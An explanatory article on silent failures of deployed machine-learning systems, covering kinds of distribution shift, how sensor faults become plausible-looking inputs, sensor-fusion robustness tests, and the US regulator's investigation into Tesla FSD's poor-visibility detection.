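# Silent failures of deployed AI systems after sensor blackout or changes in user preferences

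## Deployed models, changing data and failures that go unreported

A machine-learning model that works well when it is deployed can later give more wrong answers, even though the program still runs and the answers still have the right form. Engineers call this a silent failure. Two causes are the loss of a sensor and a change in what users want.

In a hypothetical fruit-packing house, a camera hangs over a conveyor belt, a model grades each apple as sound or bruised, and a mechanical arm pushes the bruised ones off. The software always sends the model an image, and the model always returns a grade. When the camera's cable works loose, the software sends a black image and the model grades it as sound. The arm then stays still, and the plant's logs look like those from a morning with very good fruit.

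In a second invented example, an online clothes shop ranks its stock for each customer with a model trained on two years of purchases. Over one spring, many customers start to prefer wide trousers to narrow ones, but narrow trousers stay at the top of the page. No part of the system has broken. Pages load in the usual time, people still click, and some still buy what they find there.

### What a measured accuracy refers to

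A trained model is a function, f, that takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image or a customer's past purchases together with an item on offer, and returns a prediction f(x). Training adjusts the numbers inside f until its predictions match, as closely as possible, a large set of examples for which developers have both x and the correct answer y, called the label. For an image of an apple, the label is what a person finds on cutting the apple open; for the shop, it is whether the customer wanted the item. In use, the model receives x without y. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual scheme, in which the label arrives some time after the prediction, though in some applications it never does.

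Developers test a model f by counting how often it is right on labelled examples kept out of training. The result depends on both f and the mix of examples. Accuracy is the sum of P(x, y) over every pair of input x and label y for which f(x) = y, where P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that pair. Suppose a model for an outdoor camera is right on 98% of daytime images and 70% of night images. If 5% of the images are taken at night, its accuracy is 96.6%. If half are taken at night, the same model's accuracy is 84%.

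A model's measured performance holds for data like the data used to measure it. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, notes that textbook methods assume either that the conditions in which a model is developed match those in which it is used, or that a mismatch makes no difference.

### Distribution shift and its kinds

P(x, y) is the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, which means that P(x, y) differs between the two. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

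P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The first factor gives how common each input is. The second gives how likely each answer is to be the correct one for that input. Either can change while the other stays put, and the main kinds of shift get their names from what changes and what stays. Gama and colleagues illustrate them with a person who is looking for a home, and a model that picks out relevant articles from a stream of property news:

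- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A new editor takes over and the articles read differently, but the reader wants the same ones as before.
- Label shift: P(y), the share of each correct answer, changes, while P(x|y), the kind of input that goes with each answer, does not. A crisis brings more articles about houses and fewer about holiday homes, so more of the stream is relevant.
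- Concept drift: P(y|x) changes, even if the inputs look the same. The reader buys a house and starts looking for somewhere to go on holiday, and the articles that used to be relevant no longer are.

(Label shift comes from splitting the joint distribution the other way round, as P(y)P(x|y).)

The terms for these changes vary between papers. Gama and colleagues call any change in P(x, y) "concept drift" and a change in P(y|x) "real concept drift". *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, gives "data drift" as another name for covariate shift and describes "label drift" as a shift in the model's predictions. This use of "label drift" can mislead readers into thinking that the true labels have changed. In the packing house, the predictions change to "sound" for every apple, but the true share of bruised apples stays the same.

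A bigger difficulty is that each name implies that something has stayed fixed, and the data may not show whether it has. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell label shift from covariate shift by the data alone. Concept drift can be even harder to identify. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a hypothetical case in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, while the pictures stay the same. Anyone who has only the pictures cannot distinguish this from no change at all. The clothes shop has a milder form of the same problem, because the trousers, the prices and the customers' ages have not changed.

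### Where a dead camera and a changed taste belong

The two causes seem at first to fit this scheme. A sensor fault changes how the world is recorded as x, while a change in user preferences alters y for the same x.

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, give the neat version for sensors. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by camera, with learned models that estimate how far it has strayed from the runway's centreline and how far its heading is off. If the camera degrades, they expect grainier images but the same spread of true deviations. At a new airport, with a runway of a different width, they expect both to change. (Even this may be optimistic, since an aircraft that steers by bad estimates will presumably wander, and then the true deviations spread too.)

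But P(y|x) can change even when P(y) does not. In the apple example, the image can be reduced to a single number x, which is 1 if the camera shows a bruise and 0 if it does not. One apple in ten has a bruise, and the working camera detects every one, so 90% of the readings are 0 and none of those apples is bruised. If the camera fails and the software records 0 every time, all the readings are 0 and 10% of the apples behind them are bruised. The share of bruised apples, P(y), has not changed, but P(x) and P(y|x) have. By the definition above, this is concept drift, even though what counts as a bruise is the same.

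*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) analyzes this problem in general for data in which missing values appear as zeros. It shows that a change in how often values go missing is then neither covariate shift nor label shift. If the record also flags each missing value, and the gaps arise independently of the hidden values, the problem reduces to covariate shift. In the apple example, a zero from a working camera still means no bruise, and a zero from a dead camera means a one-in-ten chance of a bruise, as it would have during training. Only the frequency of the flag has changed. However, a model whose training data contained no dead cameras has had no examples from which to learn what the flag implies.

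Without the flag, a model can do worse than if it had no sensors at all. Zhou and colleagues construct a case with two readings. For example, let x₁ vary around 0 with variance 1, let x₂ = −3x₁ + noise, and let y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise, where the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. The best model predicts 3x₁ + x₂, with an average squared error of 1. If the first sensor fails and the software records 0 for x₁, the model predicts x₂ alone. That prediction still contains the −3x₁ that the first reading used to cancel, so the average squared error rises to 10. Ignoring both sensors and always guessing the average of y would give an error of 2. Larger coefficients can make this gap arbitrarily large.

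Writers classify sensor problems differently. *Dive into Deep Learning* lists the slowly wearing lenses of traffic cameras as an example of concept shift. Storkey puts changes in measurement in a separate class, "domain shift", and *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) calls a change in the measurement system "measurement shift". Much of the disagreement comes from what x stands for. A fault leaves the relation between x and y intact if x is the scene in front of the lens, but often changes it if x is the set of numbers the model receives as its only input.

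Whether a preference change counts as concept drift also depends on what the system records. If the news service stored with each article whether the reader had bought a house yet, the relation between that fuller record and relevance could hold before and after the purchase, and the concept drift would become covariate shift. Storkey notes more generally that P(y|x) can change when an unrecorded variable changes, such as whether the camera is dead or the reader has bought a house. In practice, an engineer can wire up a signal for the state of a camera, but a system can learn what people want only from their behaviour.

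Sensor faults also differ in how much information they destroy. In a sensor blackout, the sensor delivers no usable information because its signal is lost, frozen or blocked. In sensor degradation, it still delivers a signal, but a poorer one, for example because of noise, dirt or glare. After a complete blackout of the only sensor, the recorded input x has no connection with the current correct answer y, so P(y|x) is just P(y), and the best possible prediction relies only on how common each answer is. Under degradation, x still carries some information about y, and a better model might recover part of what the present one loses. Mud over half of a lens does both, degrading the picture as a whole and blacking out whatever is behind the mud. Gama and colleagues mention a change that is neither, in which a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one of a different calibration. The new signal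 may be perfectly good, but the old relation between reading and product no longer holds.

### Two meanings of "silent failure"

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton write in *Failing Loudly* that one might hope well-designed software would give warnings when it receives unexpected inputs, but that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". The phrase has since come to mean two different things.

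In research on classifiers, "silent failure" usually refers to a single wrong prediction. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each prediction, and a system can accept the high-scoring ones and send the rest to a person. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, define a silent failure as a wrong prediction with a high score, which the confidence check therefore misses. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, address the same problem in deployed vision models, which automatically accept confident predictions, including wrong ones.

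Silent failures can occur without distribution shift. Bungert and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can produce many of them. Calibration means that confidence scores match how often the classifier is right, so 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. The other 5% are wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones.

People who run deployed systems use "silent failure" to mean something that happens over a period. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stays available and returns technically valid responses while its predictive performance, fairness, relevance or safety deteriorates. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes systems as failing "not with crashes, but through wrong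 decisions". The term has spread to language models. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves them, counts a failure as silent when the system returns the web's standard success code and passes every standard health check but the content is wrong, for instance because part of the conversation was lost on the way.

The two meanings often coincide, but not always. If the packing-house model grades black images "sound" with high confidence, the plant has both kinds of failure. If the model's confidence drops but nobody has set a threshold, there are no confident errors, yet the bruised apples still go out. In the clothes shop, it is hard to identify any single wrong answer, because a customer who scrolls past narrow trousers has not been told anything false. The ranking just serves people less well than it did. A definition of silent failure that covers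 both meanings is that a deployed system's outputs become wrong or worse while no alert, error or low-confidence flag appears.

An alert appears only if somebody has built a monitor, a separate check that watches a running system and raises alerts. The monitors that come with ordinary software track measures such as response times and error rates, which stay normal in both invented cases. A monitor that compares incoming data with the training data covers more, but its findings are ambiguous. Leest and colleagues observe that internal faults, such as corrupted data pipelines, and outside developments, such as trends and seasons, both typically appear as changes in the statistics of the data. They add that neither the source nor the size of such a change shows whether anyone needs to step in.

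## How a failed sensor turns into an ordinary-looking input

A sensor's readings pass through several pieces of hardware and software before they reach a model. A sensor fault often reaches the model as a number that a working sensor could have produced.

Suppose an alarm watches a factory machine by its vibration and its temperature. The thermometer contains a thin wire whose electrical resistance rises with heat, and one day the wire snaps. The fault then travels as follows:

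1. Physical fault: the wire breaks, and no current flows through it.
2. Sensor firmware: the small program built into the sensor unit gets a measurement that matches no possible temperature. A careful design sends a fault code. A simpler one sends the lowest or highest number it has, or stops sending.
3. Data transport: the reading crosses the plant's network in a message. If the message format has a field for the temperature but none for the fault code, the code goes no further.
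4. Default value: the alarm's software finds no usable temperature. Its formula needs one, so the software puts in a default value, such as zero, minus one, the average or the last reading.
5. Normalisation: the software converts each reading to the scale the model expects.
6. Model input: the model receives two numbers, as always.
7. Output: the model returns a score in the usual format.

The system can lose the information about the broken wire at step 2 or 3. It loses it permanently at step 4, unless the software separately records that it filled a gap. A measured 60 °C and a filled-in 60 °C are the same number, so nothing in steps 5 to 7 can treat them differently. A program that looks at many readings together might still detect the failure, because a real thermometer rarely shows exactly 60.0 °C for an hour.

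### The missing temperature

The alarm's software normalises readings by standardisation. From each reading, it subtracts that sensor's average in the training data, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically lie from that average. If the average temperature was 60 °C and the standard deviation 5 °C, a reading of 70 °C becomes 2.

The alarm averages the two standardised readings and fires at 1.5. When a bearing wears out and both readings reach 2, the score is 2 and the alarm fires. But if the thermometer has failed and the software fills in the training average, the standardised temperature is 0, so the score is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the alarm does not fire. A check for unusual temperatures would not flag this value either, because it is exactly average.

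The failed thermometer also reduces false alarms. If the two readings vary independently and follow a bell curve when the machine is running normally, about 1.7% of scores reach 1.5 by chance while both sensors work. With the temperature stuck at 0, the vibration reading alone has to reach 3, which happens about 0.13% of the time. The staff get roughly a thirteenth as many false alarms and may well conclude that the machine is running better.

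The table shows the different ways other defaults fail when the bearing is wearing out, the vibration is 2 and the true temperature is 70 °C.

| Temperature the software passes on | Standardised | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C, from a working thermometer | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 60 °C, the training average | 0 | 1 | no |
| 61 °C, the last reading before the break | 0.2 | 1.1 | no |
| 0 °C | −12 | −5 | no |
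| −1 °C | −12.2 | −5.1 | no |
| 150 °C, the top of the thermometer's range | 18 | 10 | yes |

Filling in zero or minus one for a failed sensor's temperature reading makes the alarm even less likely to go off than filling in the average, but a simple range check would catch either value. Filling in the top of the range sets off the alarm at once, which is a nuisance but prompts someone to investigate.

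The effect of a default value also depends on whether the programmer inserts it before or after standardisation. A zero inserted before standardisation means 0 °C and becomes −12, while a zero inserted afterwards means the training average. Two alarms that both "fill gaps with zeros" can therefore behave quite differently.

A default value can outlast the fault if the system learns from its own records. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which engineers retrain a model every day on the inputs it has recently received. A programmer tidies up the code that feeds the model and introduces a bug that sets one of the input numbers to −1 for part of the traffic. The model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate for that part. The faulty inputs then become training data, and the training program accepts them because −1 is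 a valid whole number. The error persists from one model to the next until somebody finds it. The paper's remedy is a schema, a record of the values each input may take, which software uses to check every new batch of data.

The damage from retraining depends on the default. Suppose engineers fit a linear model that should predict wear as v + t, where v and t are the standardised vibration and temperature and are independent of each other. If a share p of the training examples has the default c in place of t, the best-fitting model gives temperature a weight of

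1 / (1 + pc²)

where the correct weight is 1. If the software filled in the average, c is 0 and the weight stays at 1. If it filled in −1 °C, c is −12.2, and with a tenth of the examples affected the weight drops to about 0.06. The retrained model then almost ignores the thermometer, even after an electrician has replaced the wire. (A more flexible model could learn to treat −12.2 as a special case.) So in this simple example, the default that is hardest to spot does the least harm in retraining.

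### What arrives when a camera, lidar or radar fails

Self-driving cars perceive their surroundings with cameras, with radar and with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of all three by cause. Some of their entries are:

| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
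| Hardware | dead pixels | a fading laser, which shortens the range | a weakening amplifier in the receiver |
| Environment | glare, raindrops | wet asphalt that absorbs the laser light | reflections that create ghost objects |
| Calibration | drifting focus | drift with temperature | an antenna out of line with its mounting |
| Software | pixelated images after faulty colour reconstruction | lost or misordered frames | outdated lists of detected objects |

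Their fifth category, synergistic faults, holds combinations, such as a failing lidar scanner in fog.

The taxonomy takes its terms from ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. A fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a gap between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. In the factory, the broken wire is the fault, the value of 60 °C instead of 70 °C is the error, and the alarm not sounding is the failure. Hardware, calibration and software problems count as faults under this standard. Weather and dirt fall under another standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system reaches the limits of its performance. A camera with mud on its lens can therefore pass every test of its electronics.

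For the model, the cause matters less than what arrives. The simplest case is a lost signal. The driver, the program that connects the sensor to the computer, crashes and transmission stops, or water gets into the housing and short-circuits the electronics. A missing message is easy to detect, provided that the software looks for it before filling the gap. Lidar data are trickier, because the absence of an echo is normal. Open air sends none back, and Possenti and colleagues list wet roads and dark materials as surfaces that may return too little light to register. An empty patch in the data can mean a clear road, a wet one or a dead laser. (Some vision-language models, which a later section covers, even answer questions about an image that never arrived.)

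If the software keeps the most recent image in memory, a lost signal can leave the model processing the same frozen frame repeatedly. The frame is sharp and well lit and looks exactly like the training data, because a working camera took it. In the packing house, if the last apple before the freeze was graded as sound, every later apple will be too. Software can detect the freeze by checking for exact repeats, since electronic noise makes even two photographs of a motionless scene differ slightly. Developers have to add this check separately, because a model that handles each image on its own cannot compare them.

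A late reading is correct, but for an earlier moment. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a radar whose processor falls behind and sends outdated lists of objects. Such delays matter more at higher speeds. *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless racing car that reaches about 256 km/h, or 7 metres every tenth of a second. Its software stores a short history of the car's positions and speeds. It uses the timestamp on each delayed measurement to match it to the nearest moment in that history, and discards the measurement if the gap is too large. This works only if the timestamp gives the time of measurement. If the receiving computer stamps each message on arrival, the software treats an old reading as current.

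With a blocked lens, images keep arriving on time and each one is new, but part of the scene is missing. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulate raindrops on a lens by changing the brightness I of each pixel to

(1 − L) I + L (t I + (1 − t) N)

Here L is 1 inside a streak of water and 0 outside it, t is the transparency of the water, and N is random noise. The picture changes only inside the streaks, where a transparency of 0 leaves only noise, which is a sensor blackout confined to a few pixels, and values between 0 and 1 give sensor degradation. The result is still an image of the right size with brightness values for every pixel. The next section covers a US investigation into Tesla's driver assistance, which also centres on obscured cameras.

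The hardest sensor failure to notice is a plausible wrong value. A bump in the road can turn a camera slightly in its mount, or heat can shift a lidar's calibration. The data still arrive on time, vary as they should and stay within the normal range, but they are off by a nearly constant amount. If a camera has turned by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to the side of its true position, though each image looks normal on its own.

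### Availability flags and timeouts

An availability flag is an extra number that records whether a reading is real. The software sets it using a timeout, marking a sensor as unavailable once the time since its last message passes a limit.

The racing car has such a flag for each sensor signal, with 1 for a valid and up-to-date signal and 0 for one that has dropped out or timed out. A safety monitor combines the flags into three modes:

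- Normal: the car drives without extra restrictions.
- Degradation: the car slows down and plans more cautiously. It enters this mode when it loses a dedicated speed sensor but still has its other essential signals.
- Emergency stop: the car brakes at once and holds its heading as well as it can. This happens when it loses its inertial sensor (which measures acceleration and rotation), its wheel-speed signal, or both of its sources of position, satellite navigation and lidar.

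These rules handle a lost signal well, and also a late one if the delay exceeds the limit. But a flag that depends on messages arriving can't detect a plausible wrong value. If a camera has turned in its mount, has mud on its lens, or keeps resending the same frame with new timestamps, its flag stays at 1 because images still arrive on time. Shan and colleagues therefore add separate checks that compare the car's speed measurements with one another and each new measurement with the value the software predicted. They explain this monitor's rules in detail but do not describe any validation of it.

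A flag also doesn't determine what the system should do next. The factory alarm could average only the available sensors, so that a vibration of 2 gives a score of 2 and the alarm fires as it should. But under the same bell-curve assumption as before, false alarms would rise from 1.7% to 6.7% of readings, because one sensor fluctuates more than the average of two. The engineers have to choose whether to raise the threshold, accept more false alarms or stop the machine.

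### Fault tests on a car with several sensors

Cars with both cameras and lidar have another defence, multi-sensor fusion, which merges the data from both so that one sensor can make up for the other's errors. Tian and colleagues tested how well this works in Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving system that processes camera images and lidar data with separate models and then combines the results.

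They first built a library of faults by going through each sensor's components and the conditions on the road. The library has 16 types of camera fault. Seven are damage or malfunction in the camera itself, such as a lens cracked by a stone, and nine come from outside, such as rain or mist. The lidar faults include a unit knocked out of position by a bumpy road and detectors swamped by another car's high beam. They then injected these faults into simulated drives and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising candidates, to search for fault settings that led to unsafe driving.

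Apollo may also drive unsafely when its sensors are working, so in each test the researchers compared its behaviour with and without the fault to see which safety violations the fault had caused. Tian and colleagues point out that earlier work with injected camera faults did not make this comparison and looked only at systems without lidar.

The search found safety violations caused by the faults, so fusion did not fully protect the car. The researchers then reproduced more than 60% of these violations on a real Apollo vehicle, which is good evidence that many of the simulated faults are realistic. The tests do not show how often such accidents would happen on ordinary roads, because the search targeted the worst cases. They also measured unsafe driving, not whether Apollo raised an alert about the faulty sensor.

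### Training with dropped sensors

Developers can prepare a model for lost sensors by removing a sensor's data at random during training. The model then has to give good answers from the remaining data.

The two-sensor example of Zhou and colleagues from the previous section shows why this helps. The best model there uses the first reading to cancel part of the second, so its average squared error jumps when a zero replaces the first. If developers also replace the first reading with zero in 15% of the training examples, relying so heavily on the second produces large errors during training, and the best linear model has weights about 43% of their former size. Adding a flag for the missing sensor reduces the error further if the model can use a separate formula for each case.

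| Training | Error with both sensors | Error with the first sensor lost |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor always present | 1 | 10 |
| First sensor dropped in 15% of examples, no flag | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| First sensor dropped in 15% of examples, with flag | 1 | 1.9 |

Without the flag, making the model tolerant of sensor loss increases its error in normal use. After the sensor is lost, the model still does worse than a constant guess, which has an error of 2.

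A recent large-scale example is *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026), which detects cars, pedestrians and other objects from cameras and lidar. Its developers dropped sensors with a probability of 0.15 during training and tested the system on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines how well a system finds objects (mean average precision, or mAP) with how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction and speed. With all sensors working, MambaFusion reached an NDS of 77.9 and an mAP of 74.9.

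The model kept 87.9% of its NDS when it lost all cameras and 79.7% when it lost the lidar, for scores of about 68 and 62. Its mAP fell further, to 85.2% of the original without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this robustness to training with dropped sensors, but they do not report the same test for a version trained without dropped sensors. It is therefore unknown how much of the effect comes from the training and how much from the rest of the design.

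Partial faults can be worse than total ones. In another test, the mAP fell to 46.0 when the lidar lost part of its field of view, compared with about 50 with no lidar at all. The two tests had different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect this result if the training had covered missing sensors and not partly working ones. Small misalignments also reduce performance. An error of one degree and ten centimetres in the cameras' assumed positions lowered the NDS from 74.8 to 71.6 in a version with a component that corrects for misalignment, and from 73.2 to 67.9 in a version without it.

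### The cost of tolerating a lost sensor

A system that copes well with a lost sensor also gives less sign of the loss. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods mask degraded sensors but do not by themselves identify which sensor is faulty or what is wrong with it. In the MambaFusion tests, for example, adding one kind of random noise to the camera images lowered the mAP only from 74.9 to 74.6. Such a small drop is good for the driver, but nobody could tell from it that the cameras needed attention.

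The system then runs without a backup. Suppose a car has two sensors, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month, and can drive safely with either one. If mechanics replace a failed sensor at the end of each month, the car loses both only if they fail in the same month, which has about a 0.12% chance of happening over a year. If nobody notices the first failure, the chance that both have failed by the end of the year is about 1.3%, roughly eleven times as high. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Heavy snow can blind cameras and lidar at once, which makes losing both more likely.

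The racing car's rules for lost signals have this weakness too. If satellite navigation drops out while the lidar still supplies a position, the rules leave the car in normal mode, even though losing the lidar position as well will force an emergency stop. The car's design does better with measurements that arrive but look wrong. The software that estimates the car's position and speed gives less weight to a reading that differs greatly from its prediction, so a bad value does little harm. The safety monitor slows or stops the car if too many such readings occur within a short time.

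MambaFusion computes something similar internally. For each patch of ground around the car, it estimates how uncertain the camera and lidar data are and sets a weight for each, partly from the number of lidar points there. These weights would probably shift if a sensor failed, so engineers could log them and set an alert for such shifts. The published design uses them only to merge the two sensors' data.

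## Driver-assistance cameras blinded by glare, fog and dust

Sensor fusion can't protect a car that relies on only one kind of sensor to monitor the road. Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view, and so fails to warn the driver. NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has this defect.

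### The crashes and the missing warnings

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its Tesla FSD case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and 3,203,754 vehicles with FSD, whether or not anyone has seen the fault in them. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent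 incidents that might be related.

In 2024, NHTSA described the suspected fault as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. In 2026, it instead described a failure of the "degradation detection system", the software that should detect poor visibility and alert the driver. Tesla developed this software in mid-2021, when it began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and sent it to new and existing cars as an update.

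In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector either did not recognise common conditions that had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional similar crashes, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

An alert just before impact barely helps the driver. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres a second. If the driver needs 2 seconds to grasp the situation and brake, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it travels about 111 metres before it stops. The alert therefore has to come about 4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its original speed. In thick fog, the obstacle may not be visible from 111 metres away, so a useful detector has to alert the driver when the cameras can no longer show whether the road ahead is empty, even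 if it looks empty.

### One cause for two failures

Tesla has not published how its detector works. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks for the size of the detector's training data, its counts of correct and false alarms, and the cut-off at which it classifies a view as degraded. The detector is therefore almost certainly a trained classifier. FSD observes the road only through cameras, so the classifier presumably works largely from the same images as the driving software. This is an inference, as is the rest of the mechanism described here.

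Fog reduces contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background. In uniform fog, the remaining share of contrast at a distance d is

e^(−kd)

where k is larger in thicker fog. Suppose visibility is 100 metres, meaning that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance. A car 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast, and a car 111 metres away keeps less than 4%. The camera records the distant car as a smooth grey patch, and an empty road in the same fog gives nearly the same patch. The driving software finds no vehicle there. The detector then has to establish, from the same pixels, that there could be one.

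A warning system that uses the same camera images as the driving system can still work when the driving system fails. Its task is easier in one respect, since it only has to recognise the fog and not the car. A person looking through a steamed-up window likewise usually knows that the view is bad. The two systems may fail together in conditions that are hard for both, for example because such conditions were rare in the training data of each.

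The driving software and the glare detector can fail together much more often than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of cars meets glare 1,000 times. In 900 cases the glare is familiar, and the driving software misses the vehicle ahead 1% of the time while the detector misses the glare 5% of the time. In the other 100 cases the glare is unfamiliar, and those rates rise to 50% and 80%. Overall, the driving software fails 59 times and the detector 125 times. An engineer who assumed that the two fail independently would expect about 7 joint failures, but there would be about 40, almost all in unfamiliar glare.

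The availability flags from the previous section would not catch any of this, because the images keep arriving on time. A detector could use other evidence, such as the angle of the sun, which software can calculate from the car's position and the time. Whether Tesla does this is not public. Radar would help in a different way, since fog and glare hardly affect it and its failures would mostly fall on other occasions. (A later section deals with comparisons between sensors.)

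### Why the diagnosis was slow

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation (2026), Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detector the next day, seven months after the crash. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes itself and concluded that the update, had it been installed, might have affected three of them. Even in those three, an earlier alert might not have prevented the crash. Nothing in Tesla's analysis suggests that the new detector would have helped in the other six. Either the update addressed only part of the problem, or those crashes had a different cause.

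The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey describes another gap, which affects FSD crashes in general. If a crash destroys the equipment that sends data from the car, Tesla's automatic reporting system receives nothing. The data then look the same as if no crash had happened, and the worst crashes are the most likely to be missed.

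A detector's failure can also go unrecorded. The definition of a relevant crash in NHTSA's first set of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), mentioned poor visibility that the vehicle had detected or a consumer had alleged. The July 2026 letter adds poor visibility that somebody identified only after the crash. The addition matters because a car that did not detect fog presumably has no record of it in its log, so anyone who searched the logs for such records would find only the crashes in which the detector worked.

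Even with a complete list, investigators would have to work out which step failed. The detector may have missed the fog, or registered it without telling the driver, or alerted a driver who was not looking. Both sets of questions ask about alerts that were "non-driver facing", which means that the car's software can register a problem internally while the driver sees nothing. The July letter covers every step:

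| Step | Some of what NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting poor visibility | How many training examples contain fog, glare or dust? Which conditions can the system not recognise? |
| Responding to it | How long does the system take to decide whether to keep driving or hand over to the driver? |
| Alerting the driver | How long after detection does the alert appear? Can the driver dismiss it? |
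| The driver's reaction | What research has Tesla done on how quickly drivers respond? |

According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, drivers have to be looking at the screen to notice the message. The agency has asked Tesla why it made these changes and what tests it ran to check whether drivers would still recognise the need to intervene.

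The agency also asks about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. This suggests one possible reason for a gentler alert, although the agency does not mention the colour or the chime in this request. Drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off at every low sun, but if Tesla raises the threshold to prevent this, the detector misses more real cases. The agency asks Tesla what trade-offs it observed.

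Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline for some of them. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still treats the investigation as open and lists no resulting recall.

### The dispute over cameras alone

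Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the removal of radar in messages to the editor of Electrek. He wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that a high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision.

A less accurate sensor can make a combined estimate worse, depending on how the software weights it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to the car ahead, and that their errors are independent and average zero. The radar's typical error (standard deviation) is always 3 metres, while the camera's is 1 metre in clear weather and 10 metres in fog.

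| Method | Typical error in clear weather | Typical error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 m | 10 m |
| Plain average of both | 1.6 m | 5.2 m |
| 90% camera, 10% radar | 0.95 m | 9.0 m |
| Best weights for the conditions | 0.95 m | 2.9 m |

In clear weather, a plain average of the camera and radar measurements is worse than the camera alone, which supports Musk's point. But the best weighted average is never worse than the camera alone, because the software can give the radar a weight of zero. The weights that are best in clear weather hardly help in fog, because they still rely mainly on the camera. To get most of the radar's benefit in fog, the software has to detect that the camera has become unreliable. So a car with radar needs a degradation detector too, although it can also use the radar to check the camera.

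Musk's critics concentrate on bad weather. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* points out that radar can detect obstacles beyond visual range, and that Tesla switched it off even in older cars that had it. Electrek replies to Musk that high-resolution radar is now widely available, and reports that Tesla engineers had warned him about cameras blinded by rain or sun. Neither article shows how much safer a Tesla with modern radar would be, which would require comparing cars with and without it in the same conditions.

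NHTSA may have some evidence on this. Tesla gave it an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In its July letter, the agency asked for the tests and discussions behind the document. Judging by the title, Electrek expects the document to show that radar detects what cameras miss, but the contents are not public.

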